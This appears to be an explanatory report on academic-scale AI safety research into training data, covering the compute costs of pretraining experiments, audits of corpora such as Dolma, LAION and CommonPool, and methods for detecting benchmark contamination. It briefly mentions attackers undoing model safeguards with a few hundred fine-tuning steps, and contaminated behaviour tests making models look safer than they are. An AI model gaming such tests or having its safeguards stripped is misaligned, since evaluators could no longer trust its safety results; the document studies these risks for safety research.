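# AI safety research on training data at academic scale, and how far its results carry to frontier models

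## What research on training data covers, and what it costs

Research on training data is a branch of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It studies how the text, code and images a model learns from shape what the model knows and how it behaves. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, can train frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, and they disclose little about the data they use. University groups and non-profits therefore work with public datasets, models that have already been trained, and small models they train themselves.

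Academic researchers' work on training data falls into four kinds. Some groups audit datasets, systematically searching for and counting a kind of content, such as private information. Others look for contamination, meaning test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, which can inflate the model's score on the test. In training-data attribution, researchers estimate how a model's output would change if its developers had removed or reweighted particular training examples. In filtering experiments, they train small models from scratch on a corpus that lacks some material, to see what the models fail to learn.

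### The stages of training

A language model starts as a network of numbers, called parameters, set to random values. It first learns from a pretraining corpus, a body of text taken mostly from the web, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained with and without text on hazardous biology, used a public web corpus of about 410 million documents, or some 500 billion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads. It averages about three quarters of an English word, so the corpus contains roughly 375 billion words.

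Developers then filter the corpus, using rules or classifiers to choose which documents or tokens to leave out of training. Ordinary filters remove duplicates and low-quality pages, while safety filters remove text because of what a model might learn from it.

Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computation in the studies described here. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a gradient, which gives how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. O'Brien and colleagues repeated this step 119,209 times, on about 4.2 million tokens each time.

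Many developers add a shorter stage on selected data, called annealing or midtraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, this stage covered another 50 billion tokens. Half came from fresh web pages, about 30% from academic papers and encyclopaedia articles, and about 20% from instructions and questions with answers.

Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning on example conversations, training to refuse harmful requests, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. Post-training can use far less data than pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on text without medical content, then used 460,000 examples to teach the largest to chat.

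### Where the four kinds of work enter

An audit takes place at the first stage, before any model exists, so it requires no training. It mainly requires storage, search and human judgement. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, began their filtering with a keyword search, running a list of 6,178 biological terms over all 410 million documents on ordinary processors, without AI chips. About 35 million documents (8.42%) contained at least two of the terms. Determining what those documents are about is harder. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents that the list flagged were about the target topic.

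Contamination tests examine a finished model's answers, or the probabilities it gives to a text, for signs that it was trained on a benchmark. They are a form of membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. They don't require training a model either, and some versions work on closed models that outsiders can only query.

Attribution requires more access to the model. The direct way to measure what one document contributed is to retrain the model without it, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Researchers instead estimate the contribution from gradients, which they can compute only if they have the model's parameters. Outsiders therefore can't use this method on closed models.

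Filtering experiments need at least two new pretraining runs, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus. If the runs match in everything else, differences between the models come from the data, apart from the chance variation between any two training runs.

### The price of a run

The usual measure of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Computing the gradient takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

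compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each model in *Deep Ignorance* has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. O'Brien and colleagues used Nvidia H100 chips, each of which delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run job. At that rate, training one model would take a single chip 57 million seconds, or roughly 16,000 hours.

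O'Brien and colleagues report 15,632 H100-hours for a run, about five days on 128 chips, which is very close to the estimate above. They measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of six, mainly because their software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them. Their chips also ran faster than assumed above, at 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations a second including the repeated work, so the two differences cancel almost exactly.

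Rathi and Radford trained their models at the "compute-optimal" ratio of data to size, which researchers commonly take as 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, their 1.8-billion-parameter model would have trained on about 36 billion tokens, using 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 270 H100-hours.

According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October 2026, while advertised rates had a preliminary median of $3.53. The table shows the cost of both runs at each rate. For comparison, it also includes Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the training of large models, estimated that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as reported by the RAND Forecasting Initiative in September 2025.

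| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model of Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 270 | $740 | $950 |
| One model of O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 16,000 | $43,000 | $56,000 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | undisclosed | undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $950 million | $1.2 billion |

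The last row's hours and dollars are notional, since xAI does not rent its chips by the hour at these prices. The dollar figures will also go out of date sooner than the rest. H100 rents have risen 35% since January 2026, according to data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

A full experiment costs more than a single training run. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 contract, which would buy about eleven full runs at $2.74 per chip-hour. Filtering the data also takes compute, and how large its share looks depends on the unit. They put their most compute-intensive filtering set-up at 0.83% of the FLOP of one training run, but they also report that filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. That is about 2,900 chip-hours, nearly a fifth of the chip-hours used to train a model.

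Very small models cost much less to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the model's size, because a model twice as large also trains on twice as many tokens. Rathi and Radford compared four series of models, one without filtering and three with different filters, at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If every series includes all six sizes they list, training the 24 models would take about 1,600 H100-hours and cost a little over $4,000. The real cost would be higher, because very small models rarely use a chip's full capacity.

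The same arithmetic applies to studies that don't train a model. A contamination test needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so running a thousand questions of 200 tokens each through a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about seven seconds of H100 time. Attribution can take as much compute as the original training run, because computing a gradient for every example in the corpus takes the full six operations per parameter per token, so researchers usually sample the corpus or use approximations.

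### What counts as academic scale

Academic scale here means experiments that a university group or non-profit can pay for itself or run on a grant. The studies covered use language models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The term applies regardless of who employs the researchers. Rathi is affiliated with both Anthropic and Stanford, and several of O'Brien's co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

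Half a million dollars of compute seems typical for an ambitious project, though only two figures support this. They are the contract behind *Deep Ignorance* and the roughly $500,000 worth of H100 time that Geodesic reported receiving from UK AISI within a year. Geodesic is a non-profit in Cambridge, England, that studies how training data affects how a model behaves. More funding for compute may become available, since UK AISI and its partners have put together £27 million for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and the money can be spent on compute.

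The limit of 7 billion parameters applies to models that a group trains from scratch. Geodesic Research is moving away from full pretraining and now works mostly with Nemotron 3 Super, an open model of 120 billion parameters, which it alters at the midtraining stage. Only 12 billion of those parameters are active for any one token, so training on another billion tokens would take about 50 H100-hours at the rate used above. A non-profit can afford that, but not to repeat the pretraining with different data, so it has to accept whatever the model learned in pretraining.

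All of these sums are small compared with those for a frontier model. Grok 4 took about 22,000 times the compute of one *Deep Ignorance* run, if Epoch's estimate is right. Geodesic Research has access to Isambard, a British research cluster of about 5,000 GH200 chips, whose processors are closely related to the H100. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the whole cluster would need about eight years to match Grok 4's compute. The gap has probably widened since Grok 4, but there seems to be no comparable public estimate for the closed models of 2026.

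### The case for small experiments, and the doubt about them

Besides being cheap, a small experiment can vary the training data and hold everything else fixed. Two commercial models differ in data, size, architecture and post-training, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of the data. O'Brien and colleagues used one architecture throughout and repeated a little of the text in the filtered datasets, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

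Outsiders can also publish what they did. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, and withheld only the documents their filter had removed, as a precaution. Geodesic Research says a main reason it stays outside the companies is that it can share every detail with researchers inside and outside them.

The most important safety argument for studying training data is that what a model learns in pretraining is hard to remove later. Most safeguards are added after pretraining, and they tend to suppress what a model knows without removing it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind with a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer. Rathi and Radford also argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the pretrained model has it. If they are right, a lasting intervention would have to start with the training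 data, but few groups outside the large companies can test this by experiment.

It is unclear whether any of this research carries over to frontier models. Outsiders cannot see frontier corpora, so they cannot check how closely a public web corpus resembles one. Small models may also learn differently from large ones, and some are too weak to show the effect being studied. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to give a signal on those capabilities. Their models below 1.8 billion parameters did too poorly on multiple-choice tests to show whether filtering had made a difference. Even at 1.8 billion, they had to use a corpus of educational pages because models trained on ordinary web text had too little medical knowledge to measure.

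Small studies often leave out training stages as well. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no formal instruction tuning. After all the stages described above, frontier developers apply long reinforcement learning, which Geodesic Research suspects may be the most important source of misalignment (behavior that departs from what the developers intended). An experiment that stops before this stage cannot show whether the effects of the data survive it. When asked how its project might fail, the first risk Geodesic named was that its promising early results might not scale to larger models and more realistic tests.

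### Direction, order and size

The question of whether a result from small models "transfers" to large ones is too vague to test. Suppose researchers train two models of the same size, one on a filtered corpus and one on the original, and give both the same exam. The difference between their scores is the filter's effect at that size. Researchers can then test whether the filter moves a large model's score in the same direction, whether several filters keep the same order from best to worst, and whether the effect stays the same size or at least changes predictably with scale.

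A filter's effect on a small model can match its effect on a large model in direction but not in size, and the ranking of two filters can change as well. Suppose filter A lowers a small model's score by 10 points and filter B lowers it by 12. If they lower a large model's score by 9 and 4 points, both effects keep their direction, but filter A now has the larger one. If they lower it by 5 and 6 points, the order also holds, but each effect is half as large.

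What a developer needs to know about a filter's effect depends on the decision. Deciding whether a filter is worth trying requires the direction of the effect, and choosing among several filters requires their ranking. Calling a model safe because it lacks some piece of knowledge requires the size of the effect, since the claim depends on how much the model still knows. This is the most demanding of the three requirements, and the size can vary even among small models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked in the same direction at every model size they trained, but its effect was stronger in larger models. Grok 4 took about 1.3 million times as much compute to train as the largest of those models.

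## Auditing datasets by direct inspection

Auditors need to know what is in a corpus before anyone can filter it sensibly. They can read only a few hundred of its billions of documents and have to rely on software for the rest, so much of the skill is in judging how far to trust the software's counts.

### The steps of an audit

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched for extremist writing in Dolma, following the usual steps for inspecting a dataset. The Allen Institute for AI built Dolma, an open English corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, to train its OLMo language models.

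They first had to define extremism, and tried three definitions. The British government's definition covers ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or overturn liberal democracy. The researcher J. M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against another. Alex Schmid's definition lists traits such as fanaticism and a readiness to use political violence.

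Next they drew a random sample of 200,000 documents and had four language models classify each one. They ran every model with each definition separately, then with a combined prompt asking whether the document met any of the three. This allowed a consistency check, since a document that meets one definition should also be flagged with the combined prompt. Llama 3.3 failed the check, flagging 1,356 documents under Berger's definition but only 1,262 with the combined prompt. Gemma 4, a smaller and newer model, flagged 390 with the combined prompt, and another model, GPT-4o mini, confirmed 217 of those.

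Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 documents that had passed both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini, ten for each definition. Of the 30, ten contained extremist narratives and six others contained hate speech but no extremist narratives. Most of the rest were news reports, violent or partisan writing, or local political arguments that Mattheis could not place.

About half of the 30 flagged documents they read were real cases, so Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that the sample contains roughly 100, or one in every 2,000 documents. Dolma has about 5 billion documents apart from code, so that rate would give 2.5 million cases. They claim only "hundreds of thousands", which allows for a tenfold overcount. Some caution is justified, because with only 30 documents read, the share of flagged documents that are real cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

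The last step is to report the findings and remove the content. Nikolaev and Mattheis checked whether curators could remove it by blocking websites, but the extremist and hateful documents that Mattheis identified each came from a different site. Blocking would have worked better against KiwiFarms, a notorious discussion board that was the source of five documents in the sample.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

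When the content is rare, a classifier's raw count can be badly wrong, because even a tiny error rate on a huge number of clean documents produces many false alarms. Auditors who know the error rates can correct for them. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that it flags by mistake. Together they give:

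flagged rate = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If a classifier flags 1.2% of a corpus, catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, the true prevalence is (1.2 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.22%, less than a fifth of the flagged rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.8% instead, the prevalence doubles to 0.45%. To estimate a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.2 points, auditors would need to run the classifier on about 9,500 documents they know to be clean.

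Nikolaev and Mattheis avoided this problem by checking flagged documents directly. Multiplying the flagged rate by the share of flags that are correct gives the rate of real cases caught. This takes far fewer labels but leaves out every case the classifier missed, so they call their figure a lower bound. If their figure is right, about three quarters of Gemma 4's 390 flags were wrong, even though the model flagged only about one clean document in 700.

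An audit that finds no cases can only put an upper limit on their prevalence. If the prevalence is p, the chance that n random items include no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Auditors who find no cases in 3,000 random items can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below about 0.1%. At that limit, a dataset of 5 billion items would contain about 5 million cases.

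### Searching the whole corpus

Finding rare content requires searching the whole corpus, and doing that quickly requires an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. To find the first one, the software looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats, which takes about 41 steps for 1.4 trillion tokens. It finds the last occurrence the same way, and their positions in the list give the exact count.

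The index takes 7 bytes per token, so 1.4 trillion tokens need about 10 terabytes of disk. One machine with 128 processor cores and no AI chips built it in about two days, which puts the method well within academic reach. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) instead uses an FM-index, which stores the text and its index together in compressed form. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) indexed FineWeb to find problematic content. FineWeb is an open web corpus drawn from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web.

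*OLMoTrace* (2025) uses an index of a model's training data to find every passage in the model's answer that appears there word for word and can't be extended by even one token without losing the match. It then retrieves the documents containing those passages. The model could have learned the words from a matching document, but the match doesn't show that it did, especially if thousands of other documents contain the same phrase. Researchers can also use this kind of index to look for test questions in a corpus.

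Exact search finds only the phrases that auditors think to search for. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find phrases that auditors have not thought of. They trained a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, on a small sample of each corpus. This type of tokenizer merges strings that often occur together, so a spam phrase that recurs often enough becomes a single token, and auditors can find it by reading the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 11 open Chinese corpora and six Common Crawl snapshots and found widespread but uneven pollution.

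For images, auditors can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from a file. An exact hash such as MD5 changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays almost the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so auditors can search for these images without looking at them. Neither method will find an image that is not on a list.

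### Hateful captions in the LAION datasets

LAION, a non-profit, publishes large open datasets for training image models. They consist of links to images on the web, each paired with the caption from its web page. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether hateful captions became more common as the datasets grew, by comparing LAION-400M, which has 400 million pairs, with the later LAION-2B-en, which has over 2 billion.

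Birhane and colleagues sampled 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up the datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger. They used an open-source classifier called pysentimiento to score each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive language, and counted a caption if any score exceeded 0.5. The share of captions counted was 0.298% in the smaller set and 0.344% in the larger, a rise of 15%. They report a more cautious 12% by comparing the top of the first estimate's confidence interval with the bottom of the second's.

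Both are rates of flagged captions, uncorrected for the classifier's errors. If the classifier makes mistakes equally often in both sets, the false alarms cancel out in the subtraction and the rise is real. It may be larger than 15% in relative terms, because some of the 0.298% would be false alarms. But the rise is only about five captions in 10,000, and a slight change in the type of caption could produce it. One caption complaining that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants scored 0.90 for hate, so a set with more political headlines would probably get a higher rate.

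It's also unclear whether size was the cause. LAION keeps an image-caption pair only if a model scores the match between them above a threshold, and it lowered that threshold for the larger set. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation.

Their finding about filters is more useful in practice. LAION scores each image for how likely it is to be unsafe, but the score ignores the caption. Among images above the recommended cut-off, about 6% of captions were probably hateful. A curator who filters only by image would keep everything below the cut-off, where 0.24% of captions were still probably hateful. Some of these were about sexual violence against women but accompanied harmless pictures.

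### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

A month later, a different audit led LAION to withdraw its largest dataset, LAION-5B, which had about 5.8 billion links. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers relied mainly on PhotoDNA and similar tools and did not view the images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to the US clearing house for such material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

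Thiel found 1,008 links to known or likely abuse images, about one in 5.8 million. A random sample would have needed about 17 million images to have a 95% chance of including one. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) noted that the researchers had checked only part of the dataset and concluded that it probably held thousands more.

LAION replied that its dataset contained links, not images, and that it had filtered out illegal content before release. It took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and reissued it eight months later as Re-LAION-5B. In the meantime, as LAION (2024) describes, it compared its records with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with 3,114 more from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls this figure a strict upper bound,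 since many links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes the estimates of many thousands.

That claim is too strong. LAION used exact hashes, which would miss resized copies of known images and any image not on the lists. Its own figures suggest that the lists were incomplete. The two organisations' 16.2 million hashes accounted for at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's much shorter list. The safest conclusion is that LAION-5B linked to at least about a thousand such images, and that nobody knows the total.

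For the new release, LAION removed the matches and about 65 million other pairs that combined a very high unsafe score with suspicious keywords. A stricter version leaves out 176 million. LAION could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, so it asked them to delete anything that was missing from the new release.

Removing links does not change a model already trained on the images. Thiel's report recommended that developers withdraw models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), Runway removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets.

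### Personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool is a similar collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, released in 2023 for DataComp, a competition in choosing training data. Its curators warned that it very probably contained sensitive data. They used face-detection software to mark faces, and the download script blurs those faces by default.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) audited both the data and these precautions. It found credit card and passport numbers, and it estimates that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. That is about one image in 94,000, so an auditor looking through a few thousand random images would probably see none.

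A much larger problem is that the blurring software missed at least 100 million images of real human faces, by Hong and colleagues' estimate. In the curators' own test, it found 90.5% of faces, while a commercial alternative found 93.8%. At those rates, the commercial tool would still have missed about two thirds as many faces as the software they used. Users can also turn the blurring off, and the dataset includes coordinates that show where the faces are.

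By the time of the audit, the DataComp datasets had 2.2 million downloads. Hugging Face offers a tool that lets people remove their data, but they first have to know that they are in the dataset. Hong and colleagues conclude that privacy law should not treat information as free to use just because it is publicly available. The European Union's data protection law already covers such information, while California's exempts much of it.

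### Spam in a Slovak corpus

A more recent audit, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), used an AI agent to look for problems that nobody had specified in advance. It studied the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents. FineWeb2's makers ran web pages in over a thousand languages through a single set of filters.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, could count, search and sample documents but could read at most 300 per run. It had to express each finding as a rule that a computer could apply to the whole corpus. Three runs, each costing less than $3, produced seven distinct findings. The largest was a farm of machine-generated pages on two free web-hosting domains. The rule for these pages matched 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the corpus. In one crawl from early 2023, it matched 38.7% of the pages.

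The pages had passed FineWeb2's filters because they looked like ordinary Slovak and were not duplicates. Stricter thresholds would have raised the farm's share of the corpus to about 8.6%, because they would have kept 87% of the farm but only 52% of everything else.

A native speaker then labelled 255 documents without knowing which rule, if any, had selected them. In a random control group, 8% were defective, meaning junk or not properly Slovak. For six of the seven findings, the defect rate was between 53% and 100%. The seventh, a supposed farm of machine-translated pages, had looked as solid as the others before this check, but only one of its 14 labelled documents was defective, a rate no higher than the control group's.

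The 5.32% is the exact share of pages that match the rule, but only 14 of the 19 labelled pages from the farm were defective. That puts the defective share at about 3.9% of the corpus, with a plausible range of 2.7% to 4.7%. Šuppa and colleagues do not know how many similar pages their rules missed, and they relied on a single labeller.

Giving the agent's underlying model 300 documents with low language-identification scores was a cheaper way to find bad pages than running the agent. For $1.03, the model produced four rules that passed the human check, while no agent run produced more than three. The agent's advantage was that it measured each problem across the corpus. The researchers released the rules as a set of tests that runs in 0.7 seconds, along with a program that lists the matching documents for removal.

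### From contents to behaviour

An audit can show that some content is present, how common it is, and sometimes where it came from. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced a page of computer-generated nonsense in FineWeb to Nepenthes, a tool that website owners use to trap AI crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. The page's timestamp in FineWeb matched that of an archived copy in Common Crawl to the second, so both records came from the same visit to the page. FineWeb's language filter had rated the nonsense as English with 98.5% confidence.

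Direct inspection does not show what a model learns from the content. Fortune (2023) reported the Stanford group's view that the images in LAION-5B probably helped AI tools generate harmful pictures. That is plausible, since other researchers have made image models reproduce some training pictures almost exactly. But the audit counted links and did not compare models trained with and without the images, so it could not measure their effect. A developer may also have filtered the data further before training on it.

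Tests on trained models can show that they reproduce memorised data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that models of all sizes repeat personal information from their training data. But researchers need a filtering experiment or attribution to learn how much a particular set of documents affects a model.

### Whose text the filters remove

Critics object that the word lists and classifiers used to find harmful text are themselves biased. An auditor who trusts them may count harmless writing as harmful, and a curator who acts on the count will delete it. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is an early example. Its makers filtered it with lists of banned websites and toxic keywords (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). Later audits found that filtering disproportionately excluded text associated with minority identities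 (summarised in *What Carries Forward?*, 2026). Birhane and colleagues also cite research in which classifiers trained on hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in African-American English as abusive substantially more often than other tweets.

Of the 30 documents that Mattheis read in the Dolma audit, four were news reports about extremism or terrorism and one argued against extremism. Another four were political discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world, which Mattheis could not judge without more context. A filter that deleted everything the models flagged would have removed all nine.

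There is less evidence on whose images get removed, partly because developers tend to evaluate image filters by overall accuracy. LAION reported 96.1% accuracy for its unsafe-image classifier on 3,000 test images. But if 3% of a dataset is unsafe, roughly the share that LAION's stricter release leaves out, a filter that removed nothing would be 97% accurate. LAION chose the threshold for that release based on how much unsafe material it would remove. Finding out whose images were removed along with that material would require examining a sample of the 176 million removed pairs.

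Auditors can answer part of the objection by measuring error rates separately for each group. Suppose 0.2% of the documents in each of two dialects are hateful, and a classifier catches 90% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 3% of clean documents in one dialect and 1% in the other, it will flag about 3.2% of all documents in the first and 1.2% in the second. Judging by the flags alone, an auditor would think the first dialect far more hateful. Applying the correction to each dialect with its own error rates gives 0.2% for both.

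This corrects the estimate, but the filter would still delete clean documents in the first dialect three times as often. Birhane and colleagues therefore recommend that curators publish the raw scores from several classifiers, along with an evaluation of what each threshold removes, and let users choose their own thresholds. Someone training a model to illustrate children's stories could then filter more strictly than someone making stock photographs. Matching files against lists of known abuse images avoids most of the problem, because it does not rely on classifier scores that may vary with dialect or subject.

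## Detecting test contamination from a model's outputs

Developers and evaluators judge models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Most benchmarks are public, so copies end up on web pages and then in training corpora.

In safety testing, contamination can distort the result in either direction. Suppose a test of dangerous knowledge has 100 questions and a model can work out the answers to 40% of them. If it has also memorised 20 of the questions, it will score about 52 (all 20, plus 40% of the other 80), and evaluators will think it more dangerous than it is. Contamination can also make a data filter look useless, because a filtered model may still answer leaked questions. (WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, has a separate problem, which is that models can guess some answers from shortcuts in the wording.)

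Contamination of a behaviour test is more worrying, since it makes a model look safer. If a model would normally refuse 80 of a test's 100 harmful requests, but its training data included 20 of those requests with the approved refusals, it will refuse about 84. Its failures fall by a fifth, although it is no safer with requests it has never seen.

### Searching an open corpus

When a corpus is public, auditors can search it directly for test questions, using the indexes described in the previous section. They usually look for shared 13-grams, which are runs of 13 consecutive tokens. *OLMo-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is entirely public. To find texts that the models had not seen, it kept only candidates with less than 20% of their 13-grams anywhere in the corpus. The texts it kept still had an average overlap of 5.3%,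 so a few matches do not show that a text was in the training data.

Checking for shared 13-grams fails when someone rewords a question. A question of 40 tokens contains 28 overlapping 13-grams, but changing only the 13th, 26th and 39th tokens leaves none of them intact. A translation usually shares no 13-grams with the original.

Models still learn from reworded questions. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) continued training a 160-million-parameter model on text that included four copies each of questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They measured how much more familiar these questions had become than unseen questions from the same benchmark, compared with a matching run that included none of them. On a scale based on the clean model's scores, exact copies raised familiarity by 1.01, paraphrases by 0.70 and copies with the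 words shuffled by 0.44. The paraphrases covered fewer questions, so the comparison is only rough, but they clearly raised familiarity substantially, and a 13-gram search could easily miss them.

When the training text contained only the answers, the measured effect was about zero. A model might still benefit from seeing the answers, and neither kind of check would reveal it.

### Tests that use token probabilities

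For models with closed corpora, the most common approach is membership inference based on the probability the model assigns to a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which uses the fact that unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probability under the model, while memorised text contains fewer.

The auditor runs the text through the model, records the probability of each token, keeps the least likely k%, and averages the natural logarithms of their probabilities to get a score. Suppose k is 20 and a text has ten tokens. If the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the score is −4.3. If their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, the score rises to −1.4, which suggests that the model was trained on the text.

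Researchers usually measure such tests by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. Min-K% beat the best earlier method by 7.4 points on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages.

It also tends to mistake unseen text for training data when the text consists of common words, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024). Paraphrasing weakens it too. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), its average score across five models was 62.3 out of 100 (50 is chance) on short original passages and 58.1 on paraphrases.

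Min-K% needs the model's probability for every token in a text the auditor supplies. Anyone can get these probabilities from a model with public weights, but the largest providers increasingly restrict or disable them, according to *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026). A later version, Min-K%++, also needs the probabilities of every other token in the vocabulary at each position.

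### The ordering test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, designed a test with a known false-positive rate. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model should assign that order no higher probability than any other, unless it has memorised the order from training on the benchmark file.

The auditor joins the questions in their published order and records the log-probability the model gives to the whole sequence. The auditor then shuffles the questions m times and does the same for each shuffle. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model has not seen the file, is:

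p = (number of shuffles that score higher than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100. A p-value of one in a million would take almost a million shuffles, and the model would have to process the whole benchmark for each one.

Oren and colleagues avoid this computation by dividing the benchmark into about 50 blocks. Within each block, they subtract the average score of the shuffled orders from the score of the published order, then use a t-test to check whether the differences are positive on average. This version can produce tiny p-values from about 50 shuffles per block, but its false-positive guarantee is approximate, unlike the simple version's exact guarantee.

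To check the test's power, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten benchmark samples, each appearing between one and 100 times. The test reliably detected the samples that appeared ten or more times and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. It found little evidence of contamination in four public models.

The ordering test also needs token probabilities, and it detects contamination only if the model was trained on the questions in their original order. A model could memorise every answer and still pass if individual questions leaked through separate web pages, or if a developer shuffled the file before training.

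It can also give false alarms if the published order is not arbitrary. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied it to 7-billion-parameter models with multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model except the Gemma base model. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If the published file keeps them together, any competent model might assign that order a higher probability. But this would not explain why the Gemma base model passed, so some of the contamination may have been real.

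### Adding examples from the same benchmark

In-context detection measures how a model responds to additional examples in its prompt. Seeing one question from an unfamiliar benchmark usually helps the model predict the next, because the model picks up the format and style. If the model has already trained on the benchmark, the extra question adds little and may interfere with what the model has memorised. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes CoDeC, a method based on this difference.

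For each question, the auditor measures the average log-probability of its tokens twice, first with the question alone and then with another question from the same benchmark in front of it. The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions for which the second average is lower. The test takes two runs of the model per question, and 100 questions give a fairly stable score. Like the ordering test, it requires token probabilities.

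In tests on 13 models with public training data, CoDeC distinguished training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, though some reached 60%. Zawalski and colleagues recommend treating scores above 80% as a warning sign.

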